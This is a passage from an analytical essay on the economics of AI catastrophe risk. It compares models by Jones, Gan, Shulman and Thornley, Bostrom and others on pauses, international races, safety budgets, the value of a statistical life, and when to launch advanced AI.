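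Enforcement raises other problems. The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, and researchers who care least may move to countries without a pause. Governments may also find a pause hard to end. Supporters point to treaties that worked fairly well, including those limiting nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals. No published estimate of a pause's effect assigns probabilities to these possibilities, so an analyst should multiply the risk reduction from a perfect pause by the chance that the real one holds. If that chance were two in three, the worked case's 2-point reduction would fall to about 1.3 points, just short of the break-even figure, assuming that people still bear the full delay.

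### Rivals

Competition can reduce the effect of safety spending as well as the effect of a pause. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find that when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the resulting AI is more dangerous. Giving every firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, but it raises the danger on one side of a critical market size and lowers it on the other. A government that subsidises laboratories to make AI safer could therefore make it more dangerous. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public laboratory can all improve outcomes under some conditions.

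*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country, which starts six months behind, to the laboratory model. The risk figures are probabilities of a catastrophe anywhere in the world over the whole development period, not per year. If both countries race, the risk is 80%. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both do. A joint pause lowers it to 7% if it lasts 24 months and to 2.3% if it lasts 36 months.

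For the first year, then, it hardly matters whether the rival joins the pause, but the rival does limit how long the pause can last. A leader that stops alone can wait 12 months before the rival overtakes it. That is twice the rival's original lag, because in this scenario the rival gets 81% of its initial progress from copying the leader and has less to copy as it catches up. A rival with as much compute as the leader and no need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months.

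For the main figures, Gan assumes that the first country to finish the race can also end the danger from the other country's AI. If the rival's development runs its full course, the risk is 79% rather than 7% after a 24-month joint pause, and 94% after the leader's solo pause. Someone who doubts that the winner could neutralise everyone else's AI should expect much less from any pause that merely postpones the race.

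Domestic rules can also raise the global risk when there is a rival. The monthly ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but it raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down late in the period and the rival catches up when both systems are most dangerous.

An agreement between the two countries gets harder to keep over time. During a joint pause neither country's AI improves, but their compute keeps growing, so either could catch up faster if it secretly resumed development. The rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Each country therefore needs more and more monitoring to deter cheating, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and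 a verified promise by both sides to do the same safety research extends it to 25.5 months.

Those dates come from a separate calculation in which Gan assumes a catastrophe risk of 10% if both countries comply, 20% if one cheats and 40% if both race. With the much larger risks from the simulations, an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, a country that caught the other cheating would rather keep waiting than rejoin a race so likely to end in disaster, so its threat to restart does not deter cheating. An analyst evaluating a five-year joint pause should not assume that it would last five years.

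### What a year of delay is worth

Estimates in online debates about AI policy vary even more widely than these scenarios. In one forum exchange, a supporter of slowing down argued that a well-timed pause of five years or less could easily halve the risk, because it would greatly increase the total amount of safety work. An opponent doubted that any delay, however long or well timed, would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, and neither offered evidence that could have persuaded the other.

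In the worked case, a five-year delay results in 300 million lives lost, so it must lower the risk by about 3.5 percentage points to break even. If the delay halved the 10% risk, as its supporter assumes, it would save about 115 million lives on balance. If it lowered the risk by half a point, which is one reading of the opponent's "tiny", it would lose about 230 million on balance. Halving the risk in five years requires safety research to remove only 1.2% of the remaining hazard each month, a far more cautious assumption than the AI Futures Project's judgments would imply. The opponent's half a point corresponds to about 0.09% a month.

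The participants also disagreed about how much extra risk would be worth accepting to get advanced AI a year sooner. One said 0.1 percentage points of existential risk. Another called that very aggressive and guessed that no government would knowingly accept it, and that society's limit was nearer 0.01 points of extinction risk. The opponent of delay thought ordinary people's values implied closer to 1 point, since societies spend so much on health care and so little on preventing extinction. In the worked case, the rate is about 0.7 points.

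| Risk reduction that justifies one year of delay | Needed from a two-year delay | Needed from a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
| 0.7 points (worked case) | 1.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.01 points | 0.02 points | 0.05 points |

The rows differ mostly because of values. The worked case gives every present life the same weight, while the person who proposed 0.1 thought that most people care more about their children growing up than about defeating old age. That person's own rate also included the danger of waiting, perhaps a 1% chance each year of a war, pandemic or similar shock that leaves AI in worse hands. Without that danger, the rate would fall to 0.002 points. The guess of 0.01 points is about what governments would choose, and the reply was that governments already live with large nuclear risks that they could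 reduce. People may also refuse to speed AI up if that adds 0.1 points of risk, yet be unwilling to delay it to remove 0.1 points, although a cost-benefit calculation treats the two choices alike.

The exchange rate determines how much the dispute over a pause's effect matters. At 0.7 points a year, only the supporter's estimate justifies a five-year pause. At 0.1 points, a half-point reduction in risk is just enough to break even, and at 0.01 points a pause would be worthwhile even on the opponent's estimate.

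## Pricing the loss of everyone alive

The worked case could compare deaths caused by a delay directly with deaths from a catastrophe. Safety spending is measured in money, so comparing it with lost lives requires a price for a life, usually the value of a statistical life.

### From a small risk to extinction

The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $5 million. This figure is the total they would pay for small reductions in risk, not a sum for which any of them has agreed to die.

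According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, US agencies infer what people will pay to reduce their risk of death mainly from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012, because the department adjusts it for inflation and income growth.

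Jones values a life at a round $10 million. A person facing a 1% risk of death from AI would pay 1% of that, or $100,000, to remove the risk. That is more than a year of US GDP per head, which is about $86,000. The payment covers the rest of the person's life, and spread over ten or twenty years it comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year.

This step extrapolates from the evidence, because researchers usually ask about risks of around 1 in 10,000 and a 1% risk is a hundred times as large. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may be unable or unwilling to pay $100,000 to avoid the large one, since each further dollar is harder to give up. Multiplying by a hundred therefore overstates what people would pay. Jones's full model allows for this by making consumption more valuable as people give up more of it. With γ at 2, a person who has given up 15.8% of consumption values the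 next dollar about 40% more than before.

### Jones's spending model

Jones's model treats the whole population as one person who faces a single extinction risk ten years from now. The best budget is the one at which another dollar of safety adds exactly as much welfare as another dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this into a condition with three parts:

**safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

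Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of an average American's consumption. As a cautious first guess, Jones multiplies an effectiveness of 0.01 by a 1% risk and by 180, which gives 1.8%.

Effectiveness changes as spending rises, so the full calculation needs a curve that links money to risk. Jones's curve amounts to

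**remaining risk = p × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(years of GDP spent)]**

Here φ is the share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the main case, the baseline risk is 1% and φ and ξ are both 0.5, so spending a year's GDP lowers the risk to 0.75%, and unlimited spending would lower it to 0.5%. Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

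| Change from the main case | Best budget, share of GDP a year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Baseline risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Baseline risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk (φ = 0.2) | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money is less effective (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Money is more effective (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| $5 million a life | 8.3% | 0.78% |
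| $15 million a life | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget is lower than in the main case both when money is much less effective, because spending achieves little, and when it is much more effective, because a smaller sum achieves most of the possible reduction in risk. The future generation in the last row is as large as the present one, and Jones values each of its lives at twice the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life.

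Jones also works out when the best budget is nothing at all. He defines willingness to pay as the removable risk times the value of life. After ten years a 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40, so with a small discount for time the value of life falls from 180 years of consumption to about 120. The removable risk is 0.5%, which makes willingness to pay 0.6 of a year's GDP. With T for the number of years until the danger arrives, the best budget is zero if

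**ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1**

In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, above 1. If the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, willingness to pay would be a tenth as large and the product would be 0.3. Even the first dollar spent on safety would then be worth less than the consumption it replaced. Dividing φ or ξ by five would also bring the product below 1.

For his 10 million simulations, Jones drew baseline risks from 0% to 2% and values of life from $5 million to $15 million. The mean best budget was 8.1% of GDP. When he widened the range of baseline risks to 0–10%, which covers the medians in AI Impacts' surveys, the mean rose to 20.7%, and the share of simulations in which the best budget was zero fell from a third to 13%.

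### A check in dollars

These budgets look far too large on Jones's own figures. In the main case, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $136,000. It would lower the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even spending 1% of GDP a year would cost about $8,600 a person over the decade, more than the roughly $3,400 benefit of lowering the risk by about 0.03 points.

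The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 paper, and the August 2025 slides use the same figures. The model counts spending and consumption in ten-year blocks but values a life in single years of consumption, so a life counts for ten times too much. The problem appears in the zero-spending condition, which includes T because ten years of spending buy more safety than one, but omits the fact that they also cost ten times as much. Without T, the product in the main case is 0.3, and the best budget is zero.

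With a ten-year horizon, correcting the units has the same effect on the best budget as dividing the baseline risk by ten. The best budget is then 15.8% for a risk of 10% and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. These two risks are the medians from AI Impacts' surveys, so someone who trusts the surveys can still defend very large budgets. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can't defend them with this model, because the best budget is zero whenever the risk is below about 2.4%. The correction would also make the best budget zero in many more of the simulation draws, because it cuts the value of safety spending at least fivefold in every draw.

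In the worked case, where the baseline risk is 10%, the same curve implies that spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would lower the risk by about 0.33 percentage points. Each person would pay $8,600 for a benefit worth about $33,000.

### A list of measures instead of a best budget

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley take a simpler route. They estimate what specific measures would cost the US government and ask whether the benefits exceed that cost. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the coming century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war), they calculate a combined risk of at least 17%, or 1.85% a decade. The average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

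Shulman and Thornley's list of measures includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They put the cost below $400 billion over ten years and assume that the measures lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people, or at least five ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. That saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

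This result depends very little on future generations. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley chose this approach because they think voters would reject the sacrifices demanded by a policy based on the value of future people.

They consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the risk reduction than 0.1. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

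The estimated risk reduction is the weakest input. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. At $400 billion for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, a full point costs $4 trillion. On Jones's curve, with a 1% baseline risk, the first dollars spent reduce risk at a cost of about $90 trillion a point, more than 20 times as much. The value of a point to Americans at $10 million a life is about $34 trillion, which lies between the two costs. Whether safety spending passes a cost-benefit test at a risk of 1% therefore depends on how much the first few billion dollars reduce the risk, and neither work has data on that.

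The comparison is also imperfect because most of the $400 billion would go to defences against pandemics, for which the technology is better understood. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their most cautious assumptions, that sum pays for itself if it lowers the risk of global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. It would also be a large increase on worldwide spending on existential risk from AI, which was a little over $100 million in 2024, according to an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that appears in DT Next's *Future-proofing*. The case for spending ten times the 2024 amount is much easier to make than the case for spending 1% of GDP, which is more than 3,000 times that amount.

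Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments would need no new principles, because US agencies already use cost-benefit analysis. But Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, report that the agency has since stopped putting a dollar value on the lives its air-pollution rules save, on the grounds that the estimates are too uncertain. They object that the agency still counts compliance costs, which are also uncertain. The same objection applies to an AI policy analysis that includes the cost of safety work but leaves out the benefit because it is hard to measure.

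### What governments pay to stop asteroids

In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Chevalier (2025) doubts that the value of a statistical life reflects what societies will pay to avoid extinction. She compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone and from which no country can protect only its own citizens.

Chevalier puts the chance that an asteroid destroys the United States or a large part of it at 2.4 in a million per year. This includes both collisions that could end civilisation and smaller "city-killers" that hit US territory. She guesses that NASA's planetary defence work, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid, has halved the risk. Halving the risk for ten years saves about 4,100 American lives in expectation. The work cost about $3 billion by a generous count, or around $0.75 million per life saved. Jones's comparable figure, for people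 who are ten years older when the danger arrives, is $7.5 million.

The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. Chevalier counts a city-killer asteroid as killing all 340 million Americans, and she assumes that the programme also halved the risk from much larger asteroids, although the 2022 mission moved only a city-killer-sized one. If the programme halved only the risk from city-killers, and each strike would kill a million people, it would save about five lives over ten years, at $600 million each. But she counts only ten years of benefit, although she assumes that the risk has fallen permanently. Counting fifty years would cut her figure to about $0.15 million per life saved. She mentions other adjustments that would raise it, such as the continuing cost of surveillance, and still thinks that spending is probably low.

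Jones's Covid comparison also implies a low price per life. He notes that the United States lost about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. That loss is about $3,400 a person, which works out to about $1.1 million for each life saved if the restrictions saved as many people as the disease killed, or about $2.3 million if they saved half as many.

One reply is that budgets show what governments do, not what safety is worth. Chevalier accepts that Jones's figures may be the right benchmark if extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. She also cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA and 9% opposed it, so the low spending may reflect how hard it is for the public to judge small probabilities. But economists trust the value of a statistical life because it comes from what people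 do, and anyone who dismisses asteroid budgets has to explain why wages are better evidence. A reasonable answer is that a worker who takes a dangerous job bears the risk and keeps the extra pay, while a politician who prevents a catastrophe gets little credit.

Governments also spend far more on some shared dangers than on asteroids. Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6–1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change. He notes that climate trends are more predictable than AI risk and that it is less clear what AI safety spending would achieve.

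Whether a budget is worthwhile can depend on the price put on a life. The table gives the break-even risk reduction for ten years of spending, using GDP per person of $86,000. Jones calls the smallest of the three budgets "straightforward to justify".

| Yearly spending | At $14.2 million a life | At $10 million | At $0.75 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion | 0.02 points | 0.03 points | 0.4 points |
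| 1% of GDP | 0.06 points | 0.09 points | 1.1 points |
| 15.8% of GDP | 1.0 points | 1.4 points | 18 points |

With a baseline risk of 10%, Jones's curve gives a reduction of about 0.33 percentage points for spending 1% of GDP. That reduction is enough to justify the spending if a life is valued at $10 million, but far too little at $0.75 million. The difference between the usual US values hardly matters compared with that gap.

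### Whether extinction equals the sum of the deaths

Lashkari and Chevalier ask whether the death of everyone is the same loss as 8 billion separate deaths. The wage data don't show this, because workers who accept dangerous jobs expect their family, friends and society to carry on. If people care about what outlives them, extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths. A person who cares only about their own survival would pay the same to avoid dying in an extinction as to avoid an individual death. Chevalier mentions a third possibility, that the public sees extinction as less bad than the separate deaths, and notes that some philosophers doubt that extinction is bad at all.

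In *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), families can partly or fully make up for the risk of individual deaths by having children, but nothing makes up for extinction. The paper finds that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which reduces their incentive to invest in preventing it. Jones's model doesn't include this effect, because its discount rate stays at 1% a year whatever the risk from AI.

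### Who pays

Jones does not say which institution would spend the money. Chevalier assumes that national governments would, and she expects many of them to leave the spending to others, as most countries do with asteroids. At $10 million a life, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion to Americans but only $500 billion to a country of 5 million people, so a small country acting alone would reject most measures. She also fears that if the United States imposed costly limits on AI development, other countries might take more risks to gain an advantage.

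The first problem does not undermine the case for American spending, because Shulman and Thornley count only American lives and still find that the benefits exceed the costs. But it means that countries acting separately will spend less than they would together. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, but a group of countries that shared the cost would gain from it. If other countries respond by taking more risks, however, the spending will reduce risk by less, and the benefits to Americans alone could fall below the costs.

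## Valuing AI's benefits and the cost of delay

Putting a high value on each life strengthens the case for safety spending, but it also raises the cost of delay. If AI could end most deaths from disease and old age, the lives lost while developers wait count at the same high value. The size of that loss depends on how much good AI would do, which modellers describe as either faster economic growth or longer lives.

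### Faster growth and longer lives

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Incomes would double about every seven years at the 10% yearly growth in Jones's slides, and about every two years at Growiec and Prettner's top rate of 40%. Much of the gap arises because Acemoglu considered how many existing tasks AI could profitably take over within a decade, while the higher figures are for AI that can replace people in most work.

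Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, which lets an analyst compare growth with longer lives. At γ = 1, multiplying a person's consumption by k raises the value of each year they live by a fraction ln(k) ÷ 6. Doubling consumption therefore makes each year worth only about 12% more, and consumption would have to rise about 400-fold to make each year worth twice as much. Living twice as long would be worth as much as that 400-fold rise if the extra years were as good as the present ones.

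For each gain, the table shows the highest one-time risk of death that would be worth accepting to get it. The estimates for higher income assume the usual 40 more years of life, and those for longer life assume no extra income.

| What AI brings if it goes well | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Consumption rises by 0.66% | 0.1% |
| Consumption doubles | 10% |
| Consumption rises tenfold | 28% |
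| 40 remaining years become 60 | 33% |
| 40 remaining years become 1,400 | 97% |

Longer lives also account for most of the loss from delay. If a one-year delay postpones a switch from 1.75% growth to 10% growth, a person's consumption is about 7.5% lower in every later year. Over 40 years, that loss is worth about half a year of life. If growth would instead rise to 40%, the loss is worth about two years. But if AI would extend life to 1,400 years, a 0.75% chance of dying during the delay means an expected loss of more than ten years.

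Bostrom credits a 2007 paper on health spending by Jones and Robert Hall with the idea that extra years of life hold their value better than extra income. He also notes that in Jones's model of a risky AI, people should tolerate a much higher total risk if the AI lowers ordinary death rates.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's 97% launch-or-never threshold comes from a single comparison of life expectancies. He assumes that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If AI goes well, he assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, at every age. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). A launch with risk x raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, if x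 is below 97.1%.

The threshold barely depends on the figure of 1,400 years. A life expectancy of 400 years would give 90%, and 14,000 would give 99.7%. It matters much more whether AI can slow ageing at all. Bostrom also considers a case in which ageing remains unsolved and people gain only 20 years, which lowers the threshold to 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%. It rises to 67% if life after AI is also twice as good, and to 93% if it is ten times as good. With no change in quality of life, the gain would have to be only about 4.4 years for the threshold to fall to 10%, the median in AI Impacts' latest survey.

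### How long to wait

In the timing model, Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant yearly rate until a successful launch and at a much lower rate afterwards, while safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. His solution amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

**launch risk = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + s)**

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before AI, which he sets at 2.5%, m₁ is the yearly death rate after AI, 0.07%, and s is the speed of safety progress. If risk falls by 10% each year, s is 0.105 and the launch risk is 18.6%. The launch risk is 3.4% if risk halves each year and 69% if it falls by only 1%. Anyone whose baseline risk is already below the launch risk should launch at once.

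| Yearly fall in risk | Baseline risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A person who follows this rule can still launch at a large risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait is about nine years, and the launch then has a 32% risk of killing everyone. More research would lower the risk further, but in this model the deaths from waiting longer would outweigh the benefit.

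In the model, a government that waits a year has a year less left to wait, because the risk has fallen by a year's progress. One reader of the paper worried that the government would instead never launch, because each year it would look at the people then alive and calculate the same delay again.

Waiting can also go on too long because the best launch date differs from person to person. Someone old or ill enough to have a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a launch risk of about 48% when the risk falls by 10% a year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that AI is assumed to provide, so m₀ − m₁ is zero and they gain nothing from a launch until they start to age. Bostrom warns that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation could choose to wait and then hand the decision to successors who do the same.

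Bostrom also argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. On another view, a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would make the best delays much longer. Bostrom rejects this view because people may be judging the illness and loneliness of old age rather than the extra years themselves. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

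### Better lives and the discount rate

The calculation so far has weighted all future years of life equally. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth only about 33 years today, and the 40 years without AI are worth about 18. In Bostrom's equations, this lowers the launch-or-never threshold from 97% to 44%. The threshold is 61% at a 1.5% discount rate and 32% at 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects no safety progress should therefore launch at once if they don't discount, but never launch if they discount at 3%.

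These discount rates measure only a preference for earlier benefits over later ones. Bostrom leaves out the chance of dying before a benefit arrives because the death rates already cover it, and counting it twice would exaggerate the case for waiting.

The effect of discounting on the best delay depends on how good life after AI would be. The table shows the best delay when the baseline risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year.

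| Discount rate | Life after AI is as good as now | Life after AI is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

If life after AI is no better than now, the benefit of launching it is a longer life, and most of the extra years are far away. A higher discount rate shrinks that benefit but hardly changes the value of the next few decades, so people should take fewer risks with the life they already have. If life after AI is much better, the benefit starts at launch, so a person who discounts the future is unwilling to delay the launch.

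In Bostrom's formula, higher discounting shortens the wait only when life after AI is more than 1 + (m₀ − m₁) ÷ s times as good as now. The threshold is 1.23 times if risk falls 10% a year. It rises to 3.4 times if risk falls 1% a year, because slow progress makes the possible waits so long. Bostrom's tables are consistent with this. With a 1% yearly fall, an 80% baseline risk and life twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 22 years to 31.

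But better lives after AI cannot justify launching at every level of risk. With a 3% discount rate and a 10% yearly fall in risk, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to 15% if life after AI is as good as now, and to 25% if it is twice as good. This threshold never exceeds 34%, however good life becomes. Once life after AI is good enough, only the chance of reaching it matters, and dying at launch prevents that as surely as dying during the wait. Risk aversion over years of life also makes the best delays somewhat longer.

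### A short pause once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built AGI (artificial general intelligence, a term he uses loosely alongside superintelligence) but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. In his example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years and 2% a year after that.

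At those rates, a pause of 0.3 years removes about 30% of the risk, and a pause of 1.3 years removes almost half. If AGI existed today, the best pause would be 0.3 years for a baseline risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. Each of these pauses ends just as safety progress slows. These results assume a 3% discount rate, some risk aversion, and a quality of life that doubles after AI.

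The same schedule would make a pause look very good in the worked case. Waiting 1.3 years would lower the risk from 10% to about 5.2%, and a wait of that length breaks even if it lowers the risk by only about 0.9 percentage points. The worked case is much more cautious, because it assumes that two years of research would remove only a fifth of the risk. But the burst of progress is Bostrom's assumption, and nobody has yet tested it on a finished superintelligence.

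If developers could also choose when AGI arrives, Bostrom finds that they should often hurry to build it and then pause. If AGI would normally take ten years and the risk would fall by 5% a year in the meantime, the best plan for a baseline risk of 20% or 50% is to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

The plan depends on developers being able to keep the finished system under control during the pause. Bostrom's model, unlike Gan's, assumes that all of the danger comes at launch. Bostrom also considers a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI is possible, for example because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons. If the yearly death rate doubled to 5%, the best pause for a 20% baseline risk would fall from 1.3 years to about seven months. But that calculation raises only people's ordinary chance of dying during the pause and doesn't include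 any chance that the unreleased system itself kills everyone.

Developers could also use tests to decide when to launch. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very risky system after several tests, but they can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Even so, they improve expected outcomes in all eight of his scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. In one scenario they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. These gains disappear if a company or government launches on a fixed date whatever the tests show.

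### The death rate during a delay

Bostrom gets his 2.5% death rate by dividing 1 by the 40 years an average person has left. At that rate, 200 million people would die each year. The actual death rate is about 0.75%, less than a third of his figure.

The mismatch arises because he uses one constant death rate for a risk that rises with age, and no constant rate can match both life expectancy and current deaths. A rate of 2.5% gives the right life expectancy but far too many deaths over the next few years, while 0.75% gives the right number of deaths now but implies that people have 133 more years to live. The 97% threshold depends only on life expectancy, so the error doesn't affect it. The cost of a short delay depends on how many people die during it, so 0.75% is the better rate there.

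In the worked case, the change is enough to reverse the decision. At 2.5% a year, 400 million people die during the two-year delay, and the break-even risk reduction rises from about 1.4 to about 4.5 percentage points. The delay reduces the risk by only 2 points, so on balance it would lose about 210 million lives instead of saving 50 million.

The table shows how the break-even figures, in percentage points, change if AI prevents only some ordinary deaths.

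| Share of ordinary deaths that AI prevents | 0.75% die each year | 2.5% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Half | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| A quarter | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The 2-point reduction is enough in every row at the actual death rate, but at Bostrom's rate it is enough only if AI prevents fewer than about 44% of deaths.

The results of his timing formula change in the same way, because the launch risk depends on the death rate at the time of the decision. In the worked case, safety progress cuts risk by the equivalent of about 10.6% a year. With a death rate of 2.5%, the launch risk is about 18%, so a planner with a 10% baseline risk should launch at once. With a death rate of 0.75%, it is about 6%, and the planner should wait about five years. For a baseline risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the same change in the death rate lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years.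 The longer wait is an overestimate, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. Still, the results that favour an immediate launch are less secure than Bostrom's tables suggest.

The share of deaths that AI would prevent is harder to estimate than the death rate. It would be below 100% if AI could not cure every disease, if many people could not afford the treatments, or if other medical research would have saved some of the same people. New treatments also have to pass trials and reach patients around the world. This lag has a limited effect on the cost of delay, because launching AI two years later postpones the treatments by two years whether they arrive immediately after launch or a decade later.

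Medical progress without superintelligence could matter much more. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then expose people to a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. One critic objects that Bostrom gives no probability for such a breakthrough, although he models the pace of safety research in detail. In his main tables, Bostrom in effect assumes that no such breakthrough will happen. He says one is more plausible if AGI is several decades away, and in that case the short delays he arrives at would need revising.

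### What life-years leave out

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of people who die at launch. One reader noted that the model would then give the same score to a 97% risk of killing everyone and a policy that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should prefer it to the gamble, because the 3% could have descendants.

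Bostrom replied that the launch-or-never model only identifies the conditions under which a launch raises life expectancy, and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He built the later models partly because that model leaves out so much. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that many people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

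The point about unequal outcomes is a fair reply to the example, but the distinction between killing people and letting them die can also count against a launch. If a dangerous AI goes wrong, the developers who launched it cause the deaths, whereas during a delay they only fail to prevent deaths from ageing. If each death in a catastrophe counts twice as much as an ordinary one, the break-even risk reduction in the worked case falls from about 1.4 points to 0.6.

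Other critics say life-years leave out much of what living people care about, such as their children's happiness, the survival of humanity and being able to understand the world they live in. Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences. He thinks concern for children favours a longer wait but concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He suggests that AI could help people understand the world better. He says the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has not written.

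That omission matters because even a modest concern for humanity's survival changes the best launch date considerably. In the earlier example, where a baseline risk of 50% falls by 5% a year, the best wait was about nine years and the risk at launch was 32%. If people would give up a tenth of their expected years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%. This calculation keeps Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, and a lower rate would allow an even longer wait for the same sacrifice.

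In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom more broadly. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for a reckless conclusion even if he says he explored only one moral view, because Bostrom chose to publish that analysis and postpone the one that counts future people. Häggström expects most people to laugh at accepting even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks overriding them because they misunderstand their own interests would be indefensible paternalism.

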